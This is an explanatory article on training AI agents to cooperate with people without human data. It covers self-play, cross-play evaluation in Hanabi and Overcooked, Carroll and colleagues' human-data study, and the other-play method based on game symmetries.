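# Training AI agents to cooperate with people without using human data

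## The problem of cooperating with unfamiliar people

Human-AI coordination is the study of artificial agents that share a task with people, such as a driving system that merges into traffic, a robot in a kitchen, or a computer player on a human team. Such an agent often has to work with a person it has never practised with, and who may not know how it behaves. One way to prepare the agent is to train it on recordings of people doing the task. Another is to train it without such recordings, by having it practise only with other artificial agents before it works with people.

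### How an agent learns to play

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed so far. It is usually a neural network that takes in observations and outputs a probability for each available action. Reinforcement learning adjusts that network by trial and error. The designer defines a reward, a number the environment gives the agent as it plays, such as points for delivering a meal or a single point for winning. The agent plays many times without being shown correct moves, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

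An agent learning a game for several players needs other players to train with. In self-play, these are copies of the agent itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known success of this method, AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself over about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

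Behavioural cloning instead uses recorded games between people. Researchers train a network to predict the action that the person took in each recorded situation, without using reward. Silver and colleagues trained such a network on expert Go games to compare it with their self-taught one. It predicted the moves of human professionals better than the self-taught network did, yet the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training. Only playing well matters in Go, so the self-taught player's weaker predictions of human moves were not a disadvantage.

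### Why a partner is harder than an opponent

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Every finite game of this type has a minimax policy, the one whose worst result over all possible opponents is as good as possible. Sound self-play algorithms converge to it, as Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain, and in a balanced game an agent that plays it does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. (The simplest form of self-play carries this guarantee only where both players see everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that in games like poker it can go round in circles.)

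In a zero-sum game, the agent's guaranteed minimum score holds against every opponent, including people, so the agent needs no information about them. An opponent's mistakes can only help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with cooperation, using two small games in which the agent moves first and the person replies. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks the branch where the opponent's best reply leaves it 3 points. The person replies badly, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same score. The agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the person replies well, but the person replies badly and both get 1, the lowest possible score.

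The second of these is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. Many real situations are mixed-motive games, in which players have their own goals but must also coordinate. For example, drivers have different destinations, but they all want to avoid collisions. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, but their units can support one another's moves, and a player with no support makes little progress.

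Human error is only part of the difficulty, because a partner can play flawlessly and still follow a policy that doesn't fit the agent's. A cooperative game may have several equilibria (sets of policies from which no single player gains by departing), and partners who follow different ones can do badly together. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that a two-player zero-sum game may also have several equilibria, but they are interchangeable, so each player can follow a different one without doing worse.

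Two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each must step to their own left or right at the same moment. If both step left or both step right, they pass and score 1 point. Otherwise, they collide and score nothing.

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Self-play settles on one side by chance early in training, and the agent then gets the maximum score of 1 with its copy every time. By its own measure, the training has succeeded. But when the agent is paired with a stranger who also settled on a side at random, they match only half the time, for an average score of 0.5. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the same problem with robots that swerve to avoid each other, where robots from separate training runs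 crash in half of their encounters.

More training cannot fix this. Suppose the agent keeps left with probability *p*. With a stranger who is equally likely to keep left or right, its expected score is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 for any *p*. The agent could do better if it knew something about the stranger. For example, if nine in ten people in the building keep right, an agent that keeps right scores 0.9 with them on average, but it cannot learn that proportion from the rules of the game.

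Choosing a side is a convention, an arbitrary agreement that works only if all partners share it. Bakhtin and colleagues observe that a complex game may allow any number of conventions, of which people use a small subset. They conclude that self-play alone, even with infinite computing power and memory, does not guarantee good results with people. An agent that doesn't know the convention in advance may still be able to watch which side the person prefers and switch, unless the first collision ends the game. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, count this readiness to switch among the marks of a good partner.

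### Two kinds of stranger

Researchers have two easily confused names for the task of working with someone new. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced one of them, zero-shot coordination, in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. They imagine several designers who will each build an agent for a cooperative game and must choose a learning method. The designers may agree on the method but not on the strategies it produces. The motivating case is self-driving cars from rival firms that meet in traffic situations nobody rehearsed. The agents get no data on each other's behaviour and no time to update their policies, but each designer knows that the partner was trained with the same method for the same purpose.

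In the corresponding test, called cross-play, researchers run the training method several times from scratch and pair agents from different runs. In the corridor, self-play agents score 1 with copies of themselves and average 0.5 in cross-play.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older and wider problem. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, introduce it with the example of bystanders helping after a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but the helpers do not all share a language, and none of them knows who has a phone or first aid training. The challenge is to build an agent that would work well in such a group. To compare two candidate agents, Stone and colleagues propose drawing a team that is competent at some task, removing one member at random and substituting each candidate in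 turn. The better ad hoc teammate is the candidate whose teams get the higher total score over many teams and tasks. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions: the agent does not train with its teammates or agree on roles with them beforehand, it cannot alter them, and everyone shares an objective, though individuals may have further goals that do not conflict with it.

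Cooperation with people is ad hoc teamwork, because the designer's training algorithm does not produce the people. A high zero-shot score is therefore relevant to cooperation with people only under a further assumption. Treutlein and colleagues assume that separate training runs stand in for separate people who reason independently about the same problem, and that the common algorithm stands in for their common general approach. This seems reasonable for problems people solve by reasoning, but much less so for problems they solve by habit.

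Published usage is looser than these definitions. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all rewards are identical, while Strouse and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that later work extended "zero-shot" to partners trained by other methods and to human players. A "zero-shot" score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the partners were.

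### The two standard test games

Most experiments in this field use one of two common-payoff games. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards, so that all can see everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

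- **Hint:** name a colour or a rank and point out all the cards of that colour or rank in one partner's hand. This uses up one of eight information tokens.
- **Discard:** throw a card away, which recovers a token.
- **Play:** put a card on the table. If it is the next in its colour's stack, it stays there; if not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives.

The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. The score is the number of cards in the stacks, with a maximum of 25, though some shuffles make 25 impossible. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0. Bard and colleagues note that much of the research instead counts the cards played up to that point, so the same game could score 0 in one paper and 18 in another.

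Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to fully identify all 25 cards it needs to play. Good players compensate by inferring meaning from each other's choices. If a partner points out a single red card, and there was no other reason to mention it, the card is probably playable now. Experienced players also use a move called the finesse, in which the first player gives a hint that tempts the third to play a red 2 before anyone has played the red 1. The second player sees that this would be a mistake, infers that the first player must see a red 1 in the second player's hand, and plays that card without having seen it.

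Self-play agents also develop signals, but stranger ones. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human would guess. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released 1,858 two-player games between people, with an average score of 23.37. The players were practised and followed a published set of conventions. The best agents average about 24.6 when playing with copies of themselves.

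Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to test whether plain self-play is enough to prepare agents to work with people. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving point. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step, a cook moves one square, stands still or interacts with whatever is in front of it. A game lasts 400 steps.

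The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the cooks get in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, one cook is better placed to fill pots and the other to deliver. In Coordination Ring, both must travel between opposite corners without blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it, though this is not obvious. Strouse and colleagues use tomatoes, run the game for 540 steps and report deliveries instead of points, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Carroll and colleagues.

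The games are hard in different ways. In Overcooked, players can see everything, and the difficulty is coordinating who goes where and who does what. In Hanabi, each player sees their partner's cards but not their own, and most of the skill is in signalling.

### The formal model

Both games can be described mathematically as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. "Decentralised" means each agent chooses its own actions, and "partially observable" means it may see only part of the situation. "Markov" means what happens next depends only on the current state and the actions taken in it. A Dec-POMDP has nine parts in the notation of Dizdarević and colleagues.

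| Symbol | Name | In two-player Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| S | set of states | every arrangement of deck, hands, stacks and tokens |
| n | number of agents | 2 |
| Aⁱ | actions of agent i | hint, discard or play |
| Oⁱ | observations of agent i | the partner's cards and the table |
| T | transition function: the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | the effect of a move, including the card drawn |
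| R | reward function, shared by all agents | a point for each card played successfully |
| Uⁱ | observation function: the probability of each observation for agent i | conceals the agent's own cards |
| H | horizon | the maximum number of steps |
| γ | discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much later points count |

Agent i's history τⁱ is the list of everything it has done and observed so far. Its policy πⁱ(aⁱ | τⁱ) gives the probability of action aⁱ after that history. Because the history includes the effects of the partner's moves, a policy that never changes can still treat two partners differently. The expected return of a pair of policies is the average discounted sum of rewards when the two play together:

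J(π¹, π²) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H]

Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest J(π¹, π²) and can adjust both freely. Cross-play pairs the first policy from training run A with the second from run B and measures J(π¹_A, π²_B). When a person takes the second seat, the relevant score is J(π¹, h), where h is that person's policy, but self-play contains no samples of h. This model describes common-payoff games because both players share the reward function R. Mixed-motive games need a separate reward function for each player, as in the multiplayer Markov games that Bakhtin and colleagues use for Diplomacy.

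### Whether to use recordings of people

The obvious remedy is to collect samples of h, but this can be expensive. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games for each of their kitchens, which is manageable, but a new task needs new recordings. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, add that the expense recurs whenever the domain, teammates or team size changes. Hanabi is an exception, since Dizdarević and colleagues could use 101,096 two-player games that a community of enthusiasts had already played online. Strouse and colleagues also raise the privacy of the people recorded as a concern.

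Recordings also contain only the situations that people reached, so a cloned policy that drifts into any other situation has no example to copy. The cloned cooks of Carroll and colleagues sometimes got stuck walking into each other, until the researchers added a rule that broke the deadlock with a random move. A larger collection does not fully solve this problem. Even with their 100,000 games, Dizdarević and colleagues had to follow cloning with reinforcement learning, because clones cope poorly with unfamiliar positions.

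Silver and colleagues argue that human data may limit a system to the level of the people who supplied it, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that agents trained to imitate people in chess, Go and Diplomacy don't reach even that level. Silver made the general argument again in 2025, with Richard Sutton. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes them as saying that what human data can teach in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit".

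The argument that human data limits an agent to human skill is weaker for cooperation than it looks, because it applies only to an agent that copies people. A designer can also use a model that imitates people as a practice partner and train the agent to find a best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner. The agent itself is then not limited to human skill, though the human partner still limits the team's score, however the agent learned.

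The argument for imitating people is that some conventions, such as which side of a corridor people keep to, are facts about people that a simulator doesn't contain unless somebody adds them. Language is the clearest example. Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents left to invent their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

Hanabi can show whether people tell each other more than their hints literally state. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculated how likely each played card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Human pairs failed 26.2 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. For pairs of simple rule-based programs the difference was −0.6 points, largely because those programs seldom played a card that could fail. The human figure indicates that the partners' choices conveyed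 something beyond the literal content of the hints, though not how much. It does not prove that the players shared conventions, since a partner who merely tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap. It is also probably near the upper end of the range for people, because the players used a site with a published convention system. An agent that misses what hints convey beyond their literal content is at a disadvantage. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) criticises zero-shot methods on these grounds, arguing that they avoid specialised conventions by design and fail with partners who use them.

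Both camps accept that knowledge of people is useful, but they disagree about how much of it an agent needs. Hu and colleagues grant that if designers could predict human partners accurately, the problem would reduce to learning a best response to the predictions. Strouse and colleagues hold that practice with sufficiently varied artificial partners prepares an agent to adapt to people it has never seen. Bakhtin and colleagues replied in 2022 that such methods had shown some success in simplified settings but had not yet proved competitive with humans in any large collaborative setting.

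## Checking whether plain self-play is enough

Plain self-play works well enough for some tasks, and a designer can check this before collecting recordings or trying a more elaborate training method. The designer runs self-play several times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the chance events of training. Pairing agents from different runs, called cross-play, then shows how much each agent depends on playing with a copy of itself.

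### The matrix of pairings

With S training runs, the scores fill a table of S rows and S columns. The entry M(i, j) is the average score when the agent from run i plays first and the agent from run j plays second. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, summarise the table with two averages:

Self-play score = (1/S) × the sum of all M(i, i)

Cross-play score = 1/(S(S − 1)) × the sum of all M(i, j) with i ≠ j

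The self-play score is the mean of the diagonal entries of M, where each agent plays with a copy of itself, and the cross-play score is the mean of all the other entries. M(i, j) and M(j, i) can differ because the two players may have different roles.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents in each of the five Overcooked kitchens and averaged 500 games per pairing.

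| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 |

At 20 points per soup, the gap in Coordination Ring equals about six soups a game. In the first two kitchens, agents do as well with strangers as with copies of themselves.

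The individual entries matter as well as the averages. In Counter Circuit, some pairs of strangers scored as well as copies, many scored little and some failed completely, so the average of 59 does not describe a typical pair. A block of high scores away from the diagonal usually means that several runs settled on the same convention. A row and column of low scores points to one weak or unusual agent. In one set of eight runs by Wolski and colleagues, three agents were noticeably weaker than the rest. Those three take part in 36 of the 56 cross-play pairings, enough to make a sound method look bad. The researchers recommend training enough seeds to capture the different clusters of scores, and they discard versions of the training program that do poorly even in self-play.

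The usual error bars on cross-play scores are also unreliable. Ten agents give 90 off-diagonal entries, but each agent appears in 18 of them, so the entries are not independent. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, point out that the average is still unbiased, but to get a correct standard error they use each agent in only one pairing, so ten agents give five independent measurements.

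Real partners would come from different programmers as well as different seeds. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this matters by varying details of the training code, such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers. Agents trained with the same version of the code scored an average of 4.89 together, and agents trained with different versions scored 4.85. This suggests that changing only the seed is a reasonable substitute for changing the code too, though they tested only one training method (other-play, a modified form of self-play) in one card game.

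### Finding out why strangers fail

A second table can show where two agents' conventions clash. Hu and colleagues made one for each agent from 1,000 self-play games of Hanabi. Each row is the partner's last action, each column is a possible reply, and each entry is the percentage of times the agent gave that reply. If two agents have very different rows for the same action, they are likely to misunderstand each other. In one pair, the first agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second agent took that hint to mean "play your second card". The table averages over all situations in a game, so it can miss a convention that depends on which cards have already been played.

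Clashing conventions are only one possible cause of a gap. Gessler and colleagues list two others: training runs that never produced good play, and brittle policies that break down in unfamiliar situations. They illustrate brittleness with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, and the pet determines which. Bob can therefore always identify the pet by whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice pressed. Self-play agents still fail with new partners, because each Bob has learned only about the bulbs that his own Alice lights. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every partner.

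To see how much of the Overcooked gap came from brittleness, Gessler and colleagues played all pairings of their agents during training, saved every tenth state, and started later self-play games from those states. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so agents from different runs could not develop a shared convention by training together. Cross-play scores rose from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit. They conclude that poor coverage of states explains most of the gap. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where only 8 points of the gap remained. But in Coordination Ring, self-play scores also rose, and a gap of 71 points remained.

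Cooperative self-play does little by itself to reduce an agent's brittleness. In a zero-sum game, a copy of the agent gains by attacking the agent's weaknesses, which forces the agent to fix them. In a cooperative game, the copy avoids those weaknesses because exposing them would lower the shared reward, as Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

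The gap can also depend on a single training setting. Forkel and colleagues give this example, in which both players choose at the same time and receive the same score:

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks B** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent picks C** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play settles on A or B and scores 2. If half of all runs settle on each, agents paired from separate runs average 0, although C would have guaranteed them 1. Many training algorithms include an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the probabilities of different actions close together. A large enough bonus stops the agent from committing to A or B, and C then becomes its best choice. After training, the designer has the agent always take its most probable action, which removes the remaining randomness.

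In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight on this bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play stayed near 24.5. A low cross-play score may therefore reflect a poorly chosen weight rather than a limit of self-play, and Forkel and colleagues advise trying a much wider range of weights than usual. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents no longer learned to play effectively.

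### What cross-play implies about people

Hu and colleagues consider high cross-play scores a necessary condition for playing well with people the agent has never met. If agents trained by the same method can't cooperate with each other, they are unlikely to cooperate with a person, who differs from them far more. This rule is sensible but not strict, because people adapt. Carroll and colleagues had self-play agents in Cramped Room that kept to one route to the serving point even when a person stood in the way. People learned the route and moved aside, which another agent with a fixed habit might never do.

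A high cross-play score is weaker evidence than a low one, because separate runs can share a weakness that cross-play between them will not reveal. Cramped Room has almost no cross-play gap, yet when Gessler and colleagues played there with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online, putting plates on several counters stopped the agents from making progress. Some agents stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put an onion down and picked it up again.

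Runs may also agree because of the algorithm rather than the task. Bard and colleagues found that one learning algorithm, Rainbow, produced nearly the same Hanabi strategy in every run, in which agents mostly hinted ranks to indicate that the newest card was playable. They suspect that Rainbow's very short memory limited the strategies it could learn. Rainbow agents from different runs would do well in cross-play with each other, but scores dropped sharply when Bard and colleagues paired one with agents from another algorithm.

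### Carroll's test with people

Carroll and colleagues made the best-known argument that cooperative agents need human data. Since a partner's mistakes hurt both players in a cooperative game, they predicted that agents trained only with other agents would do badly with people, and that a model of people would help. Mixed human and AI teams had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but the researchers suspected that this success came from the agents' individual skill.

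Their method trains an agent with a cloned partner, in three steps:

1. **Record people.** They hired pairs of people online and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen, after removing incomplete and very poor ones.
2. **Clone them twice.** They split the recordings at random and trained a separate clone on each half. One clone became the practice partner. The other became the human proxy, which they kept for testing.
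3. **Train a best response.** They put the first clone in the kitchen, treated its moves as part of the environment, and used reinforcement learning to find the policy π that maximises J(π, clone).

In most kitchens, an agent that practised with the clone from the start learned to let the clone do the work. Carroll and colleagues solved this by starting with self-play and gradually replacing the agent's copy of itself with the clone.

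They compared the resulting agent with several others:

| Agent | How it chooses its actions |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Learns with copies of itself |
| Population-based training | Learns in a group of three agents, in which altered copies of the best agent regularly replace the worst |
| Joint planner | Calculates a near-optimal plan for both cooks, takes one step and plans again |
| Clone | Copies recorded people |
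| Cloned-partner agent | Uses a best response to the clone |
| Planner with a human model | Plans around the predicted moves of a clone |
| Gold standard | Uses a best response to the human proxy itself |

When paired with the human proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents struggled to match the clone's score, though they scored very well with agents of their own kind. The cloned-partner agent beat both and came closer to the gold standard. The proxy's mistakes can't fully explain the low scores, since the gold-standard agent did much better with the same proxy. The planners were practical in only two kitchens, but their results showed how much the quality of a planner's partner model matters. The joint planner did badly with the proxy. A planner given the exact proxy as its model did well, but one given the other clone often got stuck in loops.

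Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one of three agents: self-play, population-trained or cloned-partner. The cloned-partner agent had the highest average reward in three kitchens and roughly tied with the next best agent in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent also scored significantly more than two people playing together. The agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people.

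The advantage over self-play is less certain than that p-value suggests. The researchers removed 41 games that were broken or in which the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooperating. When those games were included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), while the advantage over population-based training remained significant. People who test a new agent's limits are realistic partners, so it is not obvious that their games should be left out.

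The agents' behaviour is consistent with self-play having made them too specialised. In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually moved in a fixed direction for each part of the task and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The cloned-partner agent used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

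Carroll and colleagues concluded that collaboration is fundamentally different from competition, and that collaborative agents must explicitly take human behaviour into account. They also raised the possibility that the clone helps because it behaves more randomly than a trained agent, which exposes the agent practising with it to more situations. In that case, it may not matter whether the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should also have made agents more robust, and because the joint planner failed too, even though it can plan from any state. But the population had only three similar agents, so it offered little variety. The planner's failure is better evidence, since much of it seemed to come from assuming perfectly efficient movement when people move much more slowly.

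The study had no practice partner that was as erratic as the clone but not based on people, so it can't show whether the clone helped because it resembled people or because it was erratic. The later improvement from varied starting states makes the second explanation more plausible, although Gessler and colleagues measured that improvement only with artificial partners. Strouse and colleagues set out to show that human data was unnecessary, and their agent later beat the cloned-partner method.

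### Which tasks cause trouble

Plain self-play is most likely to be enough when a task has one obvious good solution. Gessler and colleagues attribute the tiny gaps in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages to there being few different high-scoring strategies. They suspect that two equally good strategies caused much of the trouble in Coordination Ring.

It also helps if partners can work separately. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has their own side of the kitchen and can make soup without the other, so mismatched habits do not necessarily stop the team. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can manage alone, some pairs of strangers delivered nothing. Because the evidence comes from only five kitchens, these are reasonable warning signs but not tested predictors.

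When a task requires tight timing, small differences in when a partner acts can hurt performance. A self-play agent trains with a copy of itself that always arrives at the counter on the expected step, so a stranger who arrives two steps later may create a situation the agent has never seen. A predictable environment makes this worse. Gessler and colleagues note that if a game always starts the same way and contains no chance events, a team can play optimally by following a memorised sequence of moves, without watching each other.

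Hidden information causes failures that are harder to fix, because players must communicate and any signal works if both know it. In one kitchen that Gessler and colleagues designed, only one cook can see which recipe to make. That cook can press a button to show the other cook the recipe, at a small penalty. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. They scored 154 with their own copies and −55 with separately trained partners, who often delivered the wrong dish and lost points. Training from varied starting states raised the score with these partners only to −17, so unfamiliar situations were not the main problem.

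Varying the starting states worked better in a kitchen where the first cook could reveal the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot. It raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, compared with a self-play score of about 170. Unlike an ingredient on the counter, which could mean anything, an ingredient in the pot is part of the dish, so a new partner has a reason to interpret it correctly.

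## Other-play: training against relabelled copies

Self-play agents can settle on arbitrary signals because both copies see the game under the same labels. If one copy saw red wherever the other saw blue, they could not establish a rule such as "a red hint means play your newest card". Other-play, which Hu and colleagues proposed together with the problem of zero-shot coordination, deliberately creates this mismatch and leaves the rest of self-play unchanged.

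### The lever game

Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They score 1 point if they choose the same one and nothing otherwise. The levers are identical, so each player can only pick at random. They match one time in ten, for an expected score of 0.1.

Hu and colleagues then change one lever so that it pays only 0.9, which makes the game much easier for strangers. Strangers who still try for the full point have to guess among nine identical levers, and they average 1/9, or about 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one that differs from the rest, so if both players recognise this, they can choose it and score 0.9 every time.

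Players score highest by always pulling the 0.9 lever rather than mixing the two approaches. If each player pulls it with probability *q* and otherwise guesses among the other nine, their expected score is 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is 0.11 at *q* = 0, about 0.25 at *q* = 0.5 and 0.9 at *q* = 1.

Self-play never settles on the 0.9-point lever, because its two copies can agree on one of the 1-point levers during training and score more. In 30 runs of each method, self-play agents scored 1 point with their own copies but failed with agents from other runs. Other-play agents scored 0.9 with both.

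The 0.9 lever is the right choice only if the partner reasons in the same way. A self-play agent never pulls it, so its partner should guess among the nine 1-point levers. Treutlein and colleagues use this to separate zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent trained as a best response to many self-play agents would make that same guess, while in zero-shot coordination, designers choosing a method for everyone to use would want the one that leads to 0.9.

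### Symmetries and the two objectives

To apply this idea to other games, a designer has to state exactly which labels are arbitrary. A symmetry φ is a one-to-one relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules unchanged. In the notation of the formal model, three equations must hold for all states s and s′, joint actions a and observations o:

T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a)

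R(φ(s), φ(a)) = R(s, a)

U(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = U(o | s, a)

Φ is the set of all such relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that must reach the centre of a room. The designer can flip the room left to right, top to bottom or both, as long as the robot's commands flip too, so that "up" becomes "down", for example. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, so there are 9! = 362,880 symmetries. The 0.9 lever stays in place in all of them, because moving it would change the rewards.

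A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The relabelled policy φ(π) does in the relabelled situation what π does in the original one:

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

If π pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(π) pulls lever 7. The two training objectives differ only in the partner:

| Method | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Self-play | J(π¹, π²) |
| Other-play | the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ, each equally likely |

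In the lever game, they rank the same policies differently:

| Policy of both players | Self-play objective | Other-play objective |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull one particular 1-point lever | 1 | 0.11 |
| Guess among the nine 1-point levers | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Always pull the 0.9 lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Other-play can't create a good option where the game has none. In the corridor, where the only symmetry swaps left and right, every policy still averages 0.5, but the training score now equals what the agent would get with a stranger. If the agent could also slow down and let the other pass, as the robots in Treutlein and colleagues' work can, other-play could find that safer choice.

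The method also extends to mixed-motive games. In *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026), each agent maximises its own return, averaged over random relabellings of all the players. The agents choose between two interchangeable guesses, and the relabelling stops them from favouring one without evidence.

### Why designers who cannot confer should choose it

Hu and colleagues argue that other-play is the best method for designers who can agree on a training method but share no labels. Their proof uses two facts. First, relabelling both players the same way changes nothing, so J(π¹, π²) = J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)). Second, applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, so combining a fixed φ with every member of Φ gives all of Φ again, in a different order.

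The proof starts from the other-play objective. By the first fact, relabelling both players with a second random symmetry φ₁ leaves the score unchanged:

E[J(π¹, φ₂(π²))] = E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²)))]

By the second fact, φ₁ followed after φ₂ is itself a uniformly random symmetry, whatever φ₁ was. It can therefore simply be called φ₂:

E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²)))] = E[J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²))]

The right-hand side is the average score when each player follows its own random relabelling of π. Two designers without shared labels are in this position. Any method they use is as likely to produce φ(π) as π, so each designer ends up with a random relabelling. They can control only which π gets relabelled, and other-play chooses the one with the highest average score.

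Neither designer can gain by switching to another method while the other does not. They share a reward, so a switch that helped one would raise the pair's score above the maximum.

The argument is sound if other-play has a single best solution, up to relabelling. Hu and colleagues assumed this, but Treutlein and colleagues later showed that the assumption can be false.

### Shuffling the colours in Hanabi

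Implementing other-play requires only a small change to self-play, and the learning algorithm stays the same. At the start of each training game, the program randomly picks a symmetry for each copy separately. It then translates everything the copy observes into that copy's labels and translates the copy's actions back.

Hanabi's five colours are interchangeable, so the game has 5! = 120 symmetries, one for each way of relabelling them. When one copy hints red, the other might see a blue hint in one game and a green hint in the next. The hint keeps its literal meaning because the cards it points to are relabelled in the same way, but the copies can't give red a private meaning. Ranks are not interchangeable, since every stack must run from 1 to 5, so other-play doesn't stop the copies from giving rank hints private meanings.

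Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tested an auxiliary task in which the network learns to predict whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. For each method, they trained 12 agents (four network designs with three seeds each) and ran 10,000 games for every pairing.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
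|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

All four methods score about 24 in self-play, so that score gives no reason to prefer any of them. In cross-play, other-play adds 12.8 points to the base agent's score. The auxiliary task adds 15.1, although it has nothing to do with symmetry. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on literal information and confident predictions. Combining other-play with the auxiliary task adds another 4.4 points, for a score of 22.07, so other-play accounts for only part of that result. It is still the more general method, because the auxiliary task was built for Hanabi.

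Other-play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with larger networks developed different strategies and did worse in cross-play.

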